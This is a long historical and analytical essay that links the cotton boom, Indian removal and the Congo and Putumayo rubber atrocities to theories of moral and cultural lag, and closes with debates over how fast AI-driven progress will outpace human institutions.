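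Enslaved people did some of the work of breeding cotton. From 1839, Henry Vick of Vicksburg sent his most able enslaved workers to pick only the finest bolls from the best plants, and he grew the seed in separate fields. Planters across the South bought seed from breeders like him. Olmstead and Rhode (2010) report in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* that American cotton output rose sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860.

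### More people, worth more to their owners

The enslaved population grew from 697,681 in 1790 to 1,538,022 in 1820 and 3,953,760 in 1860, according to the US Census Bureau's *United States* (2002). It rose by 28% in the 1790s, when cotton had barely spread inland, and by 23% to 33% in every later decade, so cotton did not speed up the growth. After the United States banned slave imports in 1808, most of the growth came from births. The census figures therefore only partly support the National Archives' claim that the growth of slavery was the cotton gin's most significant effect.

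Cotton had a much clearer effect on where enslaved people lived and what owners could sell them for. The American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.* estimates that one million people were moved from the coastal states to the new cotton states between 1790 and 1860, many of them by traders who separated families. Alabama's enslaved population grew from 47,449 in 1820 to 435,080 in 1860 (*Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860*).

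Olmstead and Rhode find that the real price of an enslaved young adult man rose by 1.9% a year from 1804, while the enslaved population grew by 2.4% a year. If prices for other enslaved people rose at the same rate, the total market value of enslaved people increased about elevenfold by 1860. Each decade of delay would have made it much more expensive for a government to buy their freedom, as Parliament did in 1833.

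The growth of cotton did not require slavery. In a lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *Slavery and the History of US Economic Growth* (2020), Gavin Wright calls slavery a "pre-existing condition" of the cotton South, and he has since argued that free family farmers might have grown as much cotton. Output rose again after emancipation. The cotton gin enriched slaveholders because the law already let them own workers and take them west, where the land belonged to Native nations.

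### The Removal Act and the campaign against it

The Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole nations held much of the best cotton land in the South. The United States had guaranteed the Cherokee their remaining land by treaty in 1791. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and some of the richer families owned slaves and grew cotton. Georgia nevertheless extended its laws over their territory, and the discovery of gold there in 1828 brought in thousands of trespassers.

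In December 1829 President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for money to move the southeastern nations beyond the Mississippi River. According to History Cooperative, his request provoked the most intense public opposition the country had seen. Catharine Beecher and Lydia Sigourney organised the first national petition campaign by women. One writer, quoted in a Macmillan textbook, had already complained in 1829 that "the guilt of African slavery was enough for the nation to bear". Many southerners called the opposition hypocritical because northerners had driven out the indigenous peoples of their own region, as Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act* notes, but this history did not give southerners a claim to Cherokee land.

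The bill authorised the president to offer western land in exchange for eastern land and to pay for the journey, but it did not order anyone to leave. Senator Theodore Frelinghuysen of New Jersey proposed amendments to protect people who stayed, and the Senate rejected them. An Albany newspaper pointed out, in an article reprinted in the Cherokee Phoenix, that the rejection made the promise of free choice much less valuable. People who refused to go would live under state governments that wanted their land, and in Georgia they could not testify against a white man in court.

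The Senate passed the Indian Removal Act by 28 votes to 19. The House vote was much closer, at 102 to 97 according to Constituting America's *President Andrew Jackson Signs the Indian Removal Act*, or 101 to 97 according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, which gave slave states more than twenty extra members. Those seats probably decided the result, since most southern members supported removal. Slave owners were using political power that came from the people they enslaved to get more land for cotton.

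In *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, Jenkins and Gray (2023) find that a member's general ideology predicted his vote better than his party or region did. They also find that members who voted for removal in districts opposed to Jackson were less likely to win their next election, though by then the act was already law.

### Worcester v. Georgia and the expulsions

The Choctaw signed the first treaty under the Indian Removal Act in September 1830 and gave up their land in Mississippi. The treaty allowed families to stay and claim a plot, but the federal agent failed to register most of the claims. Thousands of Choctaw set out in the winter of 1831 without enough food or clothing, and many died of cold and cholera.

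The Cherokee went to court. Georgia had made it a crime for white people to live in Cherokee territory without a state licence, and in 1831 it sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary who supported the Cherokee, to four years of hard labour. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws had no force. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the next year and gave away Cherokee land by lottery. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, and Jackson did nothing to help the Cherokee.

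In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the whole territory, though their government had not authorised it. The chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with thousands of signatures, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee who remained. Far Outliers (2023), quoting a history of the period, reports that a quarter of them died on the way west.

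The Cherokee made up 15,000 of the roughly 80,000 Native people the government expelled, according to Garamond Agency's *Unworthy Republic*, which describes a book by the historian Claudio Saunt. Contractors carried many of them on steamboats, which also took enslaved people to the cotton states. Saunt calls the boats "floating prisons", as quoted in History News Network's *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*. Alabama's enslaved population more than doubled during the 1830s.

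Americans had recognised removal as wrong before it began. Its opponents had a treaty, a petition campaign, nearly half the House and eventually the Supreme Court on their side. But enforcement failed, and the president and Congress then helped Georgia get what it wanted. According to History Cooperative, the campaign did have one lasting effect, which was to lead some reformers to give up on sending freed people to Africa and demand immediate abolition.

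### From necessary evil to "positive good"

In the 1780s Thomas Jefferson and many other Virginia slaveholders described slavery as an evil that they could not safely give up. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". The book quoted by Far Outliers argues that Indian removal completed this change among slaveholders, and that economic self-interest was its main cause.

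James Henry Hammond of South Carolina, for example, planted some of a new Mexican hybrid cotton in 1833, was pleased with it, and planted half his crop with it the next year, according to farm records that Olmstead and Rhode cite. In 1836 he told the House of Representatives that slavery was a great blessing. In 1858 he told the Senate that nobody would dare make war on cotton.

Other events in the 1830s could explain the change equally well. In 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia, and William Lloyd Garrison began publishing a newspaper that called for immediate abolition. Slaveholders who felt under attack had more reason to defend themselves in public. A few politicians from South Carolina and Georgia had also praised slavery long before, in the first Congress. Slaveholders probably argued in response to abolitionists and refused to concede anything because cotton was profitable.

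The cotton gin cannot fully explain the retreat from antislavery in the United States. In 1784 American Methodists told members to free their slaves, but they suspended the rule the following year, eight years before Whitney built the gin, because southern members objected. Unlike the Quakers, Methodists were trying to win over a slaveholding region, and they gave up the rule to keep growing there. In 1844 the church split over whether a bishop could own slaves.

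DeLong argues in *Lash, Cash, & Cotton in the Imperial-Commercial & Early SteamPower Age* that once societies had committed themselves to equal rights, they could keep a profitable slave system only by claiming that some people were not fully human. This plausibly explains how racial theories hardened in the nineteenth century, but it gets the order partly wrong. Virginia was already writing race into its laws by 1705, when few of its lawmakers believed in equal rights for anyone.

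Slaveholders also changed the rules. Several southern states banned teaching enslaved people to read and made it harder for owners to free them. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives refused to discuss antislavery petitions. This was a reversal in the strict sense, because lawmakers removed protections and closed off debate as slavery became more valuable. Slavery ended only with the Civil War, in 1865. DeLong cites the economist Claudia Goldin's calculation that the war cost more than buying every enslaved person at 1860 prices and giving each family forty acres and a mule. But slaveholders had not offered to sell, and even Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people, turned down Abraham Lincoln's proposal to pay for their freedom.

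### Did seeds or whips make people pick faster?

Olmstead and Rhode collected the cotton-picking records of 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved people. They found that the average amount one person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. The main dispute is about how much of this increase, which neither side denies, came from better cotton plants and how much from violence.

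The historian Edward Baptist argued in an interview with HistoryNet that the rise in the amount of cotton each person picked came mainly from violence. In his account, overseers weighed each person's cotton every evening, whipped those who fell short of a quota, and raised the quota for those who met it, so enslaved people had to invent faster ways of picking. Baptist accepts that better seeds played some part, but he gives more weight to the testimony of formerly enslaved people.

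Olmstead and Rhode's best evidence that new seeds raised picking rates inland comes from Sea Island cotton, a long-staple crop grown on the coast. Breeders did not make it easier to pick, and its picking rates hardly changed in sixty years. If better methods of torture had caused the rise inland, coastal planters could have copied them and raised their own rates too.

Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, replied that the two regions organised work differently. Coastal planters set a fixed daily task, and people who finished it could stop. Inland planters made people work until dark. The regions differed in both the plant and the labour system, so comparing them cannot show which mattered.

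This is a good reply to the evidence from Sea Island cotton. One reader objected in the comments that picking rates for inland varieties rose almost as fast in the older southeastern states (1.52% a year) as in the new ones (2.13%). This isn't decisive, because Baptist's claim was about the coast, and inland planters in the older states may also have driven people until dark. Tobacco is harder for him to explain. Olmstead notes in *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (2015) that output per enslaved worker rose little in tobacco, even though planters there commonly used gangs rather than fixed tasks.

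Olmstead also asks why planters in 1800, who were already using whips and starvation rations, would have settled for a quarter of the output they could get. He adds that the amount one person picked could vary by 30% or more from day to day, so quotas could not simply have kept rising. Another reader of Baptist's post similarly argued that account books and whips already existed at the start of the century, so Baptist needs evidence of new techniques that spread after that, and he gives little.

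Better plants therefore probably explain most of the increase over sixty years, but planters still used violence to set the pace. The economist Trevon Logan argues in the same roundtable that organisation and brutal punishment are not substitutes, and that easier cotton still had to be picked at speed. John Brown, who escaped from slavery in Georgia, testified in the 1850s that overseers used the whip more when cotton prices rose in England (Pulitzer Center's *The 1619 Project*). The coercion model that explained employers' demand for forced labour at Potosí would predict this.

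Baptist's estimate of cotton's importance to the whole economy is much weaker. He puts the crop itself at about 5% of American output in 1836, then adds land, slave sales, supplies and mill workers' spending to reach almost half. Olmstead points out that this counts the same money more than once and includes sales of assets, which are not output.

### Rubber and the Congo Free State

Natural rubber turns sticky in heat and brittle in cold. In 1839 Charles Goodyear discovered that heating it with sulphur, a process called vulcanisation, prevented both, and manufacturers began to use rubber for hoses, boots and machine belts. Dunlop's tyre then created a much larger market for rubber, first in bicycles and later in cars. Newly planted rubber trees take years to mature, so for about two decades most of the extra supply had to come from wild trees and vines in tropical forests.

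King Leopold II of Belgium controlled one of the largest of these forests. In 1885 the European powers recognised the Congo Free State as his personal colony, and in return he promised free trade and an end to the slave trade, as VoxEU reports. He had used the language of antislavery to get the territory. In 1891 and 1892, short of money, he declared that the state owned all the land and everything that grew on it. He then gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two river basins in the north, and kept a majority stake in both.

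Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, describe how the companies worked. An agent at each post counted the men in nearby villages and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks, as a tax. The vines were easily damaged and became harder to find, and in one area men spent ten days out of fourteen in the forest. Agents earned more when they collected more, and they stationed armed guards from other regions in the villages. These guards held families hostage, flogged people and killed them. Soldiers had to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it. Around one post, in July 1902, the company was holding 44 chiefs in prison.

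Lowes and Montero repeat the common estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Nobody took a reliable census before the rubber trade, so this is a guess based on later counts and local reports. It covers the whole Congo and includes deaths from sleeping sickness and other epidemics. Rubber collection made the epidemics deadlier, because men in the forest could not tend their fields and hungry people died more easily, but it did not cause all of the deaths.

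### Williams, Morel and Casement

The first public objection came before the worst of the violence, from George Washington Williams, an African American historian. He visited the Congo in 1890 and published an open letter to Leopold that accused his officials of kidnapping, forced labour and trading in slaves. Leopold's supporters attacked Williams's character, and Williams died the next year.

Edmund Morel, a clerk for a Liverpool shipping line, noticed at the end of the decade that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. Morel became a full-time campaigner, and in 1903 the House of Commons asked the British government to act. The government sent its consul, Roger Casement, to investigate. One witness said that guards had shot his father and cut off his mother's hands before killing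 her. The government published Casement's report in 1904, and he and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association the same year. Missionaries supplied photographs of mutilated people, which campaigners showed to audiences in Britain and the United States.

Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, which confirmed most of the charges in 1905. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908. The settlement granted him 50 million francs, described as thanks for his sacrifices, but did not compensate the people who had collected the rubber.

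By then reports of similar abuses were coming from the Putumayo, a forest region that both Peru and Colombia claimed. Julio César Arana's company forced the Huitoto, Bora and other peoples to bring in rubber, and its overseers flogged, starved and shot those who brought too little. Benjamín Saldaña Rocca, a journalist in the Peruvian city of Iquitos, published accusations in 1907. Walter Hardenburg, an American engineer whom the company had held prisoner, took the story to a London magazine in 1909.

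Arana had registered the firm in London and hired overseers from Barbados, who were British subjects. This gave the British government grounds to send Casement in 1910. He estimated that 30,000 people had died. The government delayed publishing his findings until 1912 while it pressed Peru to make arrests, but most of the accused escaped. A British court wound up the company in 1913. Arana was never convicted and later became a senator.

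### What the concessions left behind

Lowes and Montero tested whether the Congo companies still affect people's lives by comparing places on either side of a border, as Dell did for the mita. Officials had drawn the concession borders around river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior. From the available evidence, the two sides differ little in rainfall, soil, disease and earlier population. Lowes and Montero compared people living within 100 kilometres of the borders, using household surveys from 2007 and 2014.

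| Outcome today | Inside the former concessions, compared with just outside |
|---|---|
| Schooling | About 1.4 fewer years, where the average is 5 |
| Household wealth | About 26% lower |
| Women's and children's height for age | About 9 percentile points lower |

These effects are large for companies that operated for only 14 years. To look for causes, Lowes and Montero asked 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. The companies had replaced or killed chiefs who resisted, and some of the families the companies favoured seem to have kept power.

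People whose families came from the concessions were also more trusting and more willing to share money. Nunn and Wantchekon found the opposite for the slave trade. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because their chiefs could not protect them, and that this reliance may also have let bad chiefs stay in office. That is possible, but one survey in one town is weak evidence for it.

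The main results are more robust. They survive several adjustments for similarities between neighbouring places, and most other Congolese river basins show smaller differences in the same comparison. But the 100-kilometre comparison relies on only 85 survey locations. As with the mita, migration may also explain part of the gap, since nobody recorded at the time who fled the companies. However, villages outside the two concessions also suffered under Leopold, so the comparison leaves out any harm common to both sides.

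### Whether reform or the price of rubber ended the abuses

| | New demand | First recorded objection | First protective rule | End of the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in the cotton states | 1793 | 1688 | 1808, ban on imports | 1865 |
| Removal of southeastern nations | 1793 | 1820s | 1791, Cherokee treaty | 1842, largely complete |
| Congo rubber | 1888 | 1890 | 1885, Berlin agreement | About 1908–12 |
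| Putumayo rubber | 1888 | 1907 | 1854, Peru's abolition of slavery | After 1913, gradually |

In three of these cases the protective rule was older than the new demand, so it is hard to argue that moral judgement lagged behind, at least about the basic wrong. The Congo campaign also looks fast, since Belgium took over only sixteen years after Leopold created the concessions, while the British campaign against slavery had taken fifty-one years to free enslaved people in the colonies.

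Cheap newspapers and photography helped the campaign, and so did politics. Britain had little money invested in the Congo companies, and its merchants resented Leopold for shutting them out. As in early antislavery, most supporters were condemning something that other people would have to give up. American abolitionists, by contrast, faced a cotton industry that earned over half of their country's export income by the mid-nineteenth century.

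A fall in the price of rubber cannot explain the first changes in the Congo. Prices rose until 1910, yet Abir and Anversoise left in 1906 and Leopold lost his colony in 1908. Lowes and Montero attribute the companies' departure to condemnation in Europe and the near exhaustion of the vines by 1905. It is hard to say which mattered more. Campaigners deserve much of the credit for Belgium's takeover of the government, which a shortage of rubber would not have caused by itself.

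Cheaper rubber probably did more than reform to keep the old system from returning. Planters in Southeast Asia had been growing trees from seeds that a British collector took out of Brazil in 1876, and after 1910 their rubber flooded the market. By 1913 they produced more rubber than all the world's wild forests. In the Putumayo, where Peru punished few people and Arana's associates stayed in business, the fall in price probably did more than Casement's report to reduce the violence. Even in the Congo, reform ended only one form of forced labor, and under Belgian rule officials still made villagers grow coffee, palm oil and cotton.

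## The idea of moral lag, from 1922 to 2026

The cotton and rubber booms don't fit well with the best-known theory of how technology and morals change at different speeds. William Ogburn, who named cultural lag in 1922, thought that in modern times technology usually changes first and rules follow late. In those booms, however, a protective rule usually existed before the new demand. Later writers have criticized his theory, reworked it and applied it to AI.

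### Ogburn's theory and his main example

Ogburn distinguished material culture, the physical things people make and use, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and beliefs that help people adjust to those things. At first the rules suit the conditions fairly well. Then an invention or a shortage changes the conditions, but people keep the old rules, which now do harm. Eventually they adopt better ones. The lag is the time between the change in conditions and the change in rules.

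Ogburn's most detailed example was accidents at work in the United States. When tools were simple, serious accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue an employer whose negligence had caused the injury. Machines made accidents much more common. Ogburn had no accident figures for 1870, so he applied a more recent death rate of one per thousand to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs, which gave 3,500 deaths that year. At the same rate, about 300,000 men would have died at work between 1870 and 1910. Most industrial states did not have workers' compensation, which paid injured workers almost automatically, until about 1915. Ogburn thought they had needed it since some point between 1850 and 1870, so he put the lag at about half a century.

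His own evidence shows that the law changed during that time. From 1837 in Britain and 1841 in the United States, judges accepted new defences for employers. An employer could avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been at all careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Judges were making it harder for injured workers to win just as machines were injuring more of them, which looks more like a reversal than a lag. Ogburn himself pointed out that Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so the idea was already available to Americans.

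### What critics found wrong with it

The theory remained popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, although critics had soundly attacked it as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. One complaint was that it treats technology as a force from outside society. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a biographical article, recounts that Ogburn had long wondered whether great men change history independently of social forces. In 1922 he and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, which suggested that most would have been made no matter who was alive. If so, a society has little control over which technologies it gets and can only adjust to them faster or slower.

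Even if inventions are nearly inevitable, their uses are not. Somebody would probably have invented the air-filled tyre if Dunlop had not, but nothing about tyres required King Leopold to claim every rubber vine in the Congo. Ogburn accepted that beliefs sometimes change first, as when a new religion leads people to build different temples, but he thought most modern change started with material things.

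Calling a law late also assumes that we know what the law should have been. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that talk of lag disguised judgements about what ought to change as statements about time. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) extended the theory to individuals, who suffer when their surroundings change faster than they can respond. The encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* finds in both writers the idea that there is a right balance between the parts of a culture.

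Mills's objection matters for slavery because no European legal system in 1500 forbade slavery as such, so lawmakers were not behind any standard they accepted. Slavery was still wrong in 1500, but that is a moral judgement that no timeline can establish. The idea of a lag is more useful when people broke a standard they had already adopted, as Charles V did when he withdrew his own ban on enslaving indigenous people.

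The word "lag" also makes delay sound like a slowness everyone shares, which hides the people who gain from it. This criticism is only partly fair to Ogburn. He wrote that compensation would probably have come sooner if the whole population had been workers at risk of injury, and that reforms often stall because wealthier people would have to pay for them. But he listed this as one cause among several, along with habit, a shortage of new ideas, and state legislatures that met only every two years. In the history of slavery, such self-interest was usually the main cause of delay. The encomenderos of Peru understood the New Laws, and they killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them.

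### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Rules can also come late when nobody is obstructing them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refiners and engine makers had come to rely on. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised choosing technologies that a society could alter or abandon cheaply if they turned out badly.

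Half of this dilemma describes American slavery very well, since the cotton boom kept raising the price of buying people's freedom, but the half about missing information does not fit. No one in 1793 could have predicted how far cotton would spread, but nobody needed to wait for evidence that slavery harmed the people enslaved. Montesinos had challenged the colonists of Hispaniola about it in 1511. Governments may truthfully plead ignorance of a new technology's side effects, but seldom of the harm its users inflict deliberately.

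Lawyers have a related idea, the "pacing problem". In 2009 the writer Larry Downes stated as a law that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, a law professor who co-edited a 2011 book on the subject, distinguished two causes. Lawmakers write a statute for the technology of their day, and the text then stays the same. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to revise old rules. The standard American example is a 1986 privacy act that gave emails weaker protection once a company had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and few people left messages on a server that long. The rule made little sense once people kept years of correspondence online, but Congress left it in the statute.

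This is a real problem for technical rules that contain numbers, but it explains moral failure much less well, because legislatures can act quickly when powerful people want them to. Virginia's assembly took only six years to rule out an argument that Elizabeth Key had used to win her freedom. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act within months of President Jackson's request.

### Whether technology changes morals, and in which direction

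In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), the philosopher John Danaher and the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra argue that technology helps shape what people think is right. They reject the view, found in lag theories, that morals trail behind technology towards a fixed point. Technology can give people new options, make a choice easier or harder, create new relationships, alter what people expect of one another, or shift power between them. It can also change what people notice and the metaphors they think with.

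The mechanical ventilator is a common example in this literature. It could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. Before the ventilator, hardly anyone had needed to decide whether such a patient was dead, so no existing rule had fallen behind.

Several episodes in the history of slavery fit Danaher and Sætra's list. Printers could reproduce the diagram of the *Brookes* cheaply, and missionaries could photograph mutilated people in the Congo, so people who would never see a slave ship or a rubber post could see images of what happened there. The cotton gin worked in the other direction by making it more expensive to free people. A planter who freed someone in 1850 gave up far more money than his grandfather would have. The list is a good guide to how technology affects moral beliefs,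 but it can't be used to predict whether they will get better or worse, and Danaher and Sætra don't claim that it can.

Another philosopher, Hanno Sauer, does think moral change has a direction. In *Moral Teleology* (2023) he argues that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement when the right institutions accompany them. The best evidence for a view like his is that almost every legal system once recognised the ownership of people, and no country's law now does. His claim is also more plausible than a simple faith in progress because it makes improvement depend on institutions.

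The condition makes the claim harder to test, though, since a defender can always explain a reversal by saying that the institutions were wrong. Many reversals occurred, including the return of legal slavery in Chile under Philip IV and in French colonies under Napoleon. Slavery ended in Brazil 377 years after Montesinos's sermon. A mechanism that slow might exist, but nobody living under it could have relied on it. MacAskill's view that abolition was not inevitable is also hard to reconcile with Sauer's, and we cannot decide between them from a single history.

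### Acemoglu's frontier

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that powerful people choose which technologies to develop and how to use them, and that others share in the benefits only when they have enough power to insist. They blame these choices rather than slow institutions or technology itself. One of their examples is the cotton gin, which raised productivity but made life worse for the people who worked with cotton. Acemoglu's 2025 paper, based on his Nobel lecture, presents this view in a diagram.

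The diagram has two axes, one for how well off the rich are and one for how well off the poor are. A curve, the "utility-technology possibilities frontier", marks the best combinations a society can reach. A society moves along the curve when one group gains at the other's expense, for example when unions weaken or firms invest in machines that replace workers. Better institutions or useful inventions shift the whole curve outwards, so both groups can gain, while insecurity and coercion shift it inwards. The curve bends back at its ends because an elite that takes too much discourages everyone else from working and ends up poorer itself.

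An elite may nevertheless prefer a less productive economy. In late nineteenth-century South Africa, many black farmers were prospering. Colonists took land from them, partly to get rid of competitors and partly because prosperous farmers would not work for low wages in European-owned mines. The country as a whole became less productive, but the colonists got a larger share of what it produced.

Fear of losing power can also lead an elite to block reform, even when it would gain at first. Suppose an elite receives 10 a year without reform. A reform would raise this to 12, but there is an even chance that the elite will lose power after the first year and receive only 6 a year from then on. If it accepts the reform, it gets 12 this year and can expect an average of 9 in each later year. An elite that cares only about the present will accept, while one that values each year's income at more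 than two-thirds as much as the previous year's will refuse. In this model, rulers who care more about the future are more likely to block reform.

The elite had understood the reform and rejected it, though the delay would look like a lag to someone who saw only the dates. Acemoglu also describes limits on force that worked well for some people. Colonial authorities thought it acceptable to treat indigenous people harshly, but not European settlers, and even in Australia they considered open violence against former convicts unacceptable. The same governments had the same ships and guns in both cases. Their norms had not fallen behind the technology, since those norms restrained violence against the people the authorities considered worth protecting.

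The framework explains abolition less well. It assumes that groups act mainly to protect their income and power, but many members of Parliament voted against the slave trade while British merchants still profited from it. Acemoglu gives norms and ideology a large role in determining where a society ends up on the curve, and he concedes that this part of the framework needs the most work. One way to develop it would be to add Anderson's argument that resistance by the oppressed corrects the bias of the powerful.

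Acemoglu treats colonialism, industrialisation and AI as "critical junctures", disruptions in which small differences between institutions can have very large effects. He thinks AI could push the curve outwards if firms use it to make workers more productive. If they use it to replace people at tasks people still do better, the curve could shift inwards and leave most workers much worse off. He and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980. Their estimate is evidence that technology can move income between groups on a large scale, but it does not show that different choices would have produced equally good technology.

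### Do markets weaken moral restraint?

Power better explains why planters fought for slavery than why so many sailors, clerks and small investors took part. One possible reason they took part is that trading itself makes people less careful about harm. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this idea in an experiment with students in Bonn, published as *Morals and Markets* (2013).

Students in one group chose privately between taking €10, in which case the researchers would have a healthy young mouse killed, and taking nothing, which saved it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died if not for the experiment. 46% of these students took the money. Other students bargained in pairs, a seller and a buyer, over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died; otherwise it lived and neither got any money. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or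 less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%.

Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt, see others trading, and may feel that refusing makes no difference because somebody else will make the deal. Defenders of the British slave trade used that last argument, claiming that French merchants would take over any business Britain gave up.

But the traders also had several rounds, whereas the students who chose privately decided only once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir, found that repeating the decision weakened restraint outside a market too, so the original experiment may have measured the effect of repetition rather than trade. Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann had already warned in 2015 against drawing policy conclusions from the mouse experiment.

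In a much larger project, Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2023) studied a related question, whether competition makes people behave worse. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 experiments designed by different research teams. On average, competition had a small negative effect on moral behaviour, but the results varied widely with the design. A single experiment, including a famous one about mice, is therefore weak evidence for a general law.

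If repetition is what weakens people's scruples, the finding may still apply to the slave trade, since a Liverpool merchant who sent out a ship every year made the same decision repeatedly. But it can explain only part of his behaviour. Most Europeans accepted slavery before the Atlantic trade began, so many merchants had no scruples for the market to erode.

### A century of technology in a decade

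The lag argument about AI depends on a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than ten years. It predicts that AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run. Together, these rates would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, because an increase of 2,400% is 600 times an increase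 of 4%. The gap is smaller when measured by doubling times, but their argument still works. Human research effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort every 11 weeks, which is about 80 times faster.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easiest discoveries are made first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in their model and find that total research effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century's worth of progress. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches human effort, which compounds to about ten million-fold over the decade and produces a little over three centuries' worth of progress.

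They also think there is a roughly even chance that AI could improve its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips, but their conservative scenario doesn't depend on this.

The most obvious objection is that research takes more than thinking, since somebody has to build laboratories and wait for patients to get better. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their conservative forecast. They also argue that a century of progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could offset slow ones in drug development or particle physics. This is reasonable as a definition, but it weakens the link to social disruption, because a century of progress in mathematics, unlike one in weapons or medicine, could leave daily life much as it was.

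MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about change speeding up unevenly. If everything in history sped up equally, they point out, the same events would happen in less time and nothing else would change. But people cannot think, argue or learn ten times faster. They compare the result to living through the last hundred years of technology while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They illustrate the danger with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

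Procedures can be slow even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators did not hold a key meeting on a Covid-19 vaccine until almost a month after the manufacturer announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires fifteen days' public notice. Ogburn made much the same complaint about legislatures that met every two years.

The British campaign against slavery took 51 years. If technology moved ten times faster, as in the forecast, and campaigners did not, about five centuries' worth of technological change would take place during a campaign of that length. The comparison is crude, since the delay came largely from the planters' political power, and AI might help campaigners as well as their opponents. But reformers would still have to deal with a practice that had changed many times since their first petition.

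MacAskill and Moorhouse do not argue that faster progress would be worse overall, and their proposals are mostly ways to prepare in advance.

### Whether human organisations will set the pace

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, made a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They developed the idea with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will still depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities.

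Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by two questions: whether someone takes AI's potential seriously, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable system and a changed society. Many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first and ignore the second. Kapoor and colleagues find the same habit in some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Other people see the obstacles but want to keep existing professions and rules as they are. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

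Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. A sceptic replies that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than finding drugs. They agree with the sceptic, but also ask whether regulators could speed up testing while keeping it safe.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both expect human institutions to be slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that decisions will arrive faster than people can make them, while Kapoor and colleagues think that slow institutions will limit how quickly AI changes anything. Who is right depends largely on whether AI can have major effects before slow organisations adopt it.

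Some older technologies spread slowly and others quickly. Mercury refining took about twenty years to spread from Mexico to Potosí, where refiners depended on Toledo's government for mercury and workers. The cotton gin spread much faster because any grower with a workshop could copy it. Potosí also shows that a society in which organisations set the pace is not necessarily gentler, since the government there finally removed the bottleneck by forcing men into the mines.

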